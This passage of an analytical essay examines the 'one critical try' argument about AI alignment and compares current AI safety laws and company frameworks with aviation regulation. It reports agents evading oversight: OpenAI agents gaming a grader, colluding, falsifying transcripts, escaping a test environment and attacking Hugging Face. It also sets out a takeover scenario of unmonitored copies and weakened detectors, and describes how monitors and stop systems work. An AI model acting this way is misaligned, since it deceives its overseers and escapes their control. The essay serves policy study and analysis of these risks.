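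The estimate becomes much better after a failure. The FAA could calculate the danger from MCAS in 2018 because it knew what the fault was and how many aircraft had it. An AI developer that can reproduce a failure can measure how often the next model repeats it and how much a proposed fix helps, as Anthropic did when it ran newer models through its simulation of Mythos 5's attack. It is therefore much easier to justify holding back a model that shares a known fault than delaying every new model by a fixed number of months.

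## What if the first serious AI failure cannot be undone?

Investigators could learn from the Comet and Challenger disasters and the Hugging Face attack because each left plenty of people alive, in charge and able to change the next design. Some AI researchers think an advanced AI could fail in a way that makes such learning impossible. If they are right, even applying aviation's norms strictly to AI would not be enough, because people can learn from a failure only if they notice and survive it.

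### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error.
2. A sufficiently capable AI with goals its developers did not intend could stop them from correcting it, for example by copying itself to computers they do not control, disabling their monitors or killing them.
3. Developers can safely test only systems too weak to do this, and those tests may not predict how a stronger system will behave once it can.
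4. The first system strong enough to succeed is therefore a trial that nobody can repeat if it goes wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought people could solve the problem if they had enough time and could keep retrying. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the critical moment to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AIs have when they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

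Few people dispute the first step. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

### When trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, listed ways for trial and error to fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Two were already familiar. AI might suddenly become much more capable, so the first system after the jump has to be right, or an AI might deliberately behave well until it no longer needs to. Wentworth thought the case for some more mundane problems was more robust.

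Training can hide a problem without fixing it. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Wentworth argues that training an AI on human approval does the same thing, because it removes the faults people notice and keeps the ones they miss. This is too strong as a general rule, since training on approval ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users, and people noticed within days. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool a grader, which is close to what Wentworth feared.

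Developers may also not know which hazards to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and shares the plans, without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The generator works perfectly in tests. Aircraft engineers miss hazards too, but a crash draws attention to what they missed and regulators can ground the fleet, whereas nobody can recall plans that have already spread around the world.

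Feedback can also be too slow. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use. Or the goal may be hard to measure. In an example Wentworth quotes, an experimenter can easily find out which message persuades a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her was a good decision.

These cases show that trial and error can fail, but they don't show that AI would kill everyone. Humanity survived leaded petrol, for example. Wentworth replies that humans have survived their hidden mistakes so far only because it is hard to wipe out the species with 20th-century abilities. He also advises researchers to concentrate on worlds where trial and error fails, since humanity probably survives in the others. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence of how likely those worlds are.

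### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the challenge as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without a catastrophe.

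Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book compares this challenge with three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer defences have to hold against an intelligent attacker who searches for unusual cases. A superintelligence would combine these difficulties, and could itself be the attacker.

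Engineers do succeed in all three fields. In 2024, NASA repaired a computer fault on Voyager 1 from about 15 billion miles away. But Voyager could not resist the repair, and its engineers understood its computers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, and say this requires strong predictive theories. Engineers certify aircraft structures in roughly this way, but AI developers have no such theory.

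Kraus doubts that analogies can settle the matter. He points out that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI's predecessors were mostly harmless chat assistants. He wrote that in December 2025, and the AI agents of 2026 have weakened his point. His criticism of the book's fictional takeover is more persuasive. In that story, a company does no real safety testing on its new model, and nobody suspects that an AI could be behind a series of advanced cyberattacks. In reality, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, although it took nine days.

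### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists planning the first atomic bomb in 1942 had to consider a failure that nobody would survive. Edward Teller worried that the explosion's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Bethe thought the chance was very low.

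Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the calculation. The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air radiates energy away. The physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the air loses three units of energy for every unit that fusion produces, the safety factor is 3 and the fire dies out. It can spread only if the factor falls below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose pessimistic values, basing the rate of fusion on the full size of the nuclei and assuming that each reaction released the maximum possible energy. The calculated losses still exceeded the energy produced at every temperature.

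The physicists could do this because they knew which reaction to fear most, could reduce the danger to one comparison, and could bound the numbers they lacked. The laws of physics also apply to a bomb that nobody has exploded, and nitrogen does not behave differently during a test. AI developers cannot write down a similar condition for when a model will turn against them, and they do not know how to bound what a more capable model might do.

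Even the physicists' proof was incomplete when they tested the first bomb. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument a year later, in 1946, and admitted that some other kind of burning remained a distant possibility and that the argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory began measuring the reaction and found fusion to be less likely than Teller had assumed.

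Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The physicists had shown that igniting the atmosphere was very implausible, but they had not measured its probability.

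In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, got a different calculation wrong. Their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that their model had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson. A calculated risk is the risk if the calculation is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

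P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 100. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻²), which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. A safety case for an AI could arrive at a tiny number in the same way, and that number would mean very little unless reviewers were almost certain that the reasoning was sound.

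### One chance or many?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks developers will have many chances to learn how to control AI. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that AI becomes more capable gradually, so developers who are failing to control it will see increasingly large failures long before one that kills everyone. But he thinks humanity could have many chances to solve the problem and still fail.

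Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing a weak AI to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be safe as dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Barak answers that the colleague would first work as an intern, then as a manager, and perhaps later as a real mayor. He would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while still making mistakes at everything else. Yudkowsky replies that gradual progress still leads from failures people can observe to failures that kill the people observing them.

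A gradual increase in ability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. One commenter on Barak's review imagines an AI whose chance of successfully taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, it will try on day 18. They will probably catch it and learn something, but there is an 18 percent chance that the AI will succeed and they will lose everything.

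Barak also expects some copies of a model to expose the others. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, there would be about a 0.004 percent chance that none did. But copies of the same model tend to make the same decisions, so 1,000 copies may provide little more warning than one.

Other critics treat weaker models as prototypes. One quoted in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* points out that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as a complex task that people got right on the first try after practising where the stakes were lower. Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the landing two months before Apollo 11. But the Moon was the same for both crews, whereas a more capable AI would have options that its prototypes lacked. Carlsmith recognises this difference as the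 core of the worry.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people may need to align only an AI that can do a year's research by itself. That AI would align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Critics replied that this assumes the first AI is already trustworthy, even though Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Errors could also build up across handovers: if each had a 99 percent chance of preserving the AI's good behaviour and nobody repaired the failures, the chance of it lasting through 50 handovers would be about 61 percent. The essay argues that an AI that follows instructions fairly well could build one that follows them better. That might happen, but developers should not count on it, because OpenAI's agents helped one another to cheat.

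Containment could also make a failure survivable. Kraus notes that intelligence is not power, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would give a hostile AI fewer ways to do harm. Cheaper models could monitor it for signs of malice. These defences are worth having whether or not the one-chance argument is right, but they limit the harm only if they hold against the most capable system that ever tests them.

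### Was the Hugging Face attack a warning?

The events of 2026 fit Barak's prediction fairly well. OpenAI's agents left each other forbidden notes in May, took control of an internal service in June and attacked another company in July, each failure worse than the one before. The events also fit his gloomier remark, because OpenAI missed the first two chances to stop.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was much more alarmed. In a personal essay that August, she judged that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Her scenario starts inside an AI company, where agents secretly run unmonitored copies of themselves, weaken the systems that could detect them, and draw newer models into the group. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control AI development. By then, governments and armies may depend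 on AI too. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months, a much more limited forecast than a takeover in that time.

Her essay makes a good case that a large failure can arrive before developers expect it. She had investigated such behaviour professionally and was still surprised by how many agents were involved and by their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the others. But the attack does not show that the agents were seeking power or survival, since most were trying to undermine a grader. "Half of the way" also cannot be measured, because nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are.

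Cotra was less sure that the next warning would be as clear. The agents were hiding evidence from an automated grader and made little effort to fool people. Agents that did try to fool people might leave far fewer traces, and a company might play down whatever it found. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming argues in the discussion of his review that as models learn to recognise tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they see, its observed rate will fall towards zero and look like progress.

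Developers can collect better evidence than the number of incidents:

| What to examine | Would suggest many chances | Would suggest one chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals that researchers plant in a model | Other teams keep finding them as models improve | Stronger models hide them successfully |
| Misbehaviour after a fix | It falls even when the model believes the situation is real | It falls only in tests the model recognises |
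| Explanations of earlier failures | They predict how the next model will fail | Each model fails in a new way |
| How failures come to light | Monitors catch them early | Outsiders find them late or by accident |

The 2026 record mostly supports the pessimists' view in the last row. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki, and Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. OpenAI's experiments on its own training are more encouraging, because OpenAI could reproduce part of the failure.

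Such experiments are also limited because researchers can most easily study models that are bad at hiding, and these may differ in important ways from models that are good at it.

### Proof before the trial

If the argument holds, explaining each failure before building the next model is not enough. Before developers train or connect an AI that might be able to prevent its own correction, they should have to show that it could not do so or would not try, using evidence that does not depend on the AI behaving well in tests. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb attempted something similar when they calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can show this for a superintelligence today, so in practice the norm would ban training or connecting AIs above some level of capability.

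Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which countries would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Carlsmith suggests trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over, which might avoid some critical tries while still letting people use very capable AI. The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 are also milder than the treaty.

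People can support a rule of this kind without being convinced of the argument. If someone gives it a 10 percent chance of being right, and thinks the first such AI would then have even odds of causing a catastrophe, their estimate of the risk should be at least 5 percent, more than 16,000 times the limit Compton reportedly set. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that this reasoning could prohibit almost anything if somebody imagined a bad enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but those probabilities are still opinions, and the formula from Ord and colleagues applies to arguments for doom as well as to arguments for safety.

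Knowing where to set the limit is also hard. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows how many rungs there are. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not support this comparison. A government that set the limit too low could raise it as evidence improved, though people would lose the benefits in the meantime. If it set the limit too high, it might not be able to correct the mistake. A limit that bound only careful developers could also leave the first dangerous attempt to a careless one, so a national law would not be enough.

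## What do laws and company rules require now?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to explain one model's failure before training or releasing the next. EU law requires some testing before release. California mainly requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Companies set the most detailed rules on training and internal use themselves, and they can usually change them.

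### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

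The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Signatories promise to assess a model fully before putting it on the market, to send the AI Office a report, and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself. Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators, but they may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. This exception resembles aviation's changed product rule and has the same weakness, because both depend on someone noticing when a small change matters.

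The rules are looser before release. The Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so an experimental model that a company never sells may not be covered at all. The Code calls for only lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. Deadlines for other incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. The report must include the company's own root-cause analysis, but it needs to mention near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident.

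If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The Commission could probably use this power against a model that shared an unexplained fault with its predecessor, but it is not required to.

### California and New York

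California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The law requires large developers to publish a summary of their test results with each new model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It does not specify which tests to run or what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

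A large developer must also follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the original or the revised version, whereas the operator of a British nuclear plant needs the regulator's permission to proceed. The penalties are also small. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be roughly 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

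New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended since, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days and creates a state office to oversee developers.

OpenAI supported both laws and wants other states to copy them until Congress acts. In September, Lehane also endorsed four California bills then on their way to the governor. Among them, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would register AI auditors and set standards for them. A list of qualified auditors would help, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

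### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

Federal testing before release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests some models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It relies on agreements with developers, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed with its predecessor in August 2024. The center cannot block a release because of the results. Officials can sometimes intervene by other means, as the administration did in June when it restricted foreign access to Fable 5, but a company cannot know in advance what will prompt such a step.

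The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. It would require every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish safety information and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

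The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe a test that a model must pass. The risk must be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

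The Secretary could use this power to stop a successor model, but could not easily use it to delay one until an incident was explained. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials would have to show that the next model was about to cause a catastrophe, when the problem might be that nobody knew what it would do. The bill also gives them no power to demand documents or testimony about an incident, and it would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

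Other bills come closer to aviation's system of approval before use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its session ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

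### The rules compared

| | Tests before release | Before staff use or further training | Who checks | Reporting | Independent investigation | Power to stop a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation (US)** | Required | Test flights need FAA permission | FAA, partly through manufacturers' staff | Accidents and some serious incidents; most near misses voluntary | Yes, by the NTSB | FAA can refuse an unsafe design but need not wait for the cause |
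| **EU AI Act and Code** | Required | Lighter tests, at points the company chooses | AI Office; usually outside evaluators | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | No | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **California SB 53** | Whatever the company's framework promises | Framework must cover internal use | Attorney general can sue | Critical incidents, within 15 days | No | None |
| **New York RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | As in California | As in California | New state office; attorney general | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | No | None |
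| **US federal testing** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Commerce Department | None required | No | None |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | No set tests | No set tests | Auditors; Commerce Department | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | No | Only for an imminent catastrophe |

The AI rules differ most clearly from aviation's in how they handle investigations. No AI law in the table provides for an inquiry like the NTSB's, in which the manufacturer cannot narrow the scope.

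### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" suggests why. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
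- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third. The damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), which rules out the second. Only the fourth is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and tried to deceive its grader, and deception can count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But officials would also have had to conclude that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

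A law like this will miss most precursors, because it mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt. Under the same approach, the reactor operators at Davis-Besse would have had nothing to report in 1977. The FRONTIER Act would catch more precursors, because three of its four reporting triggers do not depend on harm. One trigger is loss of control of a model, which would probably include an escape from a test environment.

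OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
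4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference in 2026. OpenAI's staff knew by about May 26 that agents were reaching the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report then would at least have brought the question to someone outside the company. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. The fifth matters because agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

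Reports alone might have changed little, though. The FAA had thousands of records of close encounters near Reagan National and did not act on them, and an AI agency could also collect reports of near misses without studying them. GovAI's seventh recommendation partly addresses this by having someone check the repairs. But a developer could meet all seven recommendations and still train its next model during the investigation.

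OpenAI now supports a narrower duty. Lehane wrote that if a model under development or evaluation breaks through another organisation's security and gets into protected systems or confidential data, the developer should have to notify the victim promptly in writing. That duty would cover the Hugging Face incident, but not the failed attempts that came before it.

Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also voluntarily agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement.

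### OpenAI's rules

Of OpenAI's two main frameworks, only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to satisfy the law. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and its public safety summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

Under the governance framework, OpenAI tests models before deployment and does not deploy any whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. It treats a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since better tools or instructions may show that the model can do more. After an incident, its response teams look for the root cause, and the company takes steps to address it.

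But the framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so the assessments probably did not cover it. OpenAI also describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first Critical model because, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

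eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by then OpenAI already considered its first framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. This is a good argument for letting companies update their rules quickly. It also shows how much depends on companies choosing to make them stricter.

On November 18, OpenAI set out rules for three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff, and release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes how the safeguards change between stages.

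During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models, because it does not think current alignment methods are reliable enough to prevent harm by themselves. It keeps the models off the internet behind three layers of barriers and uses teams of its strongest models to look for a way through.

The second stage, when employees start using a model for ordinary work, carries some risk because the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. So before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying past work by its coding agent, Codex. Before release, it runs more safety tests, publishes the results and has outsiders test the most capable models.

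OpenAI can also now stop research jobs in 35 seconds, much faster than before. When an agent escaped on September 20, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that makes the faster stop possible. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program, and if the central system fails, the models stop too. However, the system cannot speed up the decision to stop a job, and in June the on-call staff saw an alert and decided to let the test continue.

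Nearly all the people who make these decisions work for OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The main check on those leaders is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee can halt a release, and OpenAI cannot simply abolish that power because it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California this arrangement when it restructured in 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

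### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's 2025 overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that company policies typically included conditions for halting development and plans to revise the policy periodically. Such revisions can weaken the halting conditions, as happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors continued. The new version commits Anthropic to regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals, and includes a much narrower commitment to delay development.

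Anthropic's argument may be correct, but no aircraft manufacturer would be allowed to skip a test because a rival had skipped it. SB 53 did not prevent the change because it only requires a company to publish and justify its revisions.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this review for large-scale internal use. This is important because such a model could affect its successor long before any customer used it. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets the thresholds and reviews the evidence itself.

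### Auditors and a standards body

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Altman had earlier promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. The programme is still an improvement on six days on site after an attack, but OpenAI has no legal duty to continue it.

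In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, check whether a company's safety claims were true, and compare its practices with agreed standards. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from a short, limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second-lowest as the next goal for the most advanced.

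This order is sensible because the higher levels need methods that do not exist yet. But an audit against agreed standards is only as good as those standards. OpenAI wants leading developers to start writing them together, "with or without government support", as Lehane put it. He said the effort would complement compulsory federal rules rather than replace them. Until Congress passes such rules, the companies would be writing standards for themselves, and any of them could leave the effort.

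### Agreed limits on capability

In the newest proposal, made on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

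They did suggest a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability *p* to each fragment that actually comes next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

If the model gives four successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a value that companies agreed not to go below.

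In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes someone at METR who says it should work better than a limit on computing power, because developers keep getting more from the same chips. OpenAI published its own scores, even though this let competitors see where it stood.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't reflect what the model learns in reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, since OpenAI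 traced part of the July attack to habits its models learned in reinforcement learning.

Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 percent of the overall pace (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly to those models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably spend more on other methods.

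Still, the proposal includes a condition that the laws lack. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's version, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Companies would reach that milestone before the next big step in capability, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. But the promise would be voluntary, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a similar one.
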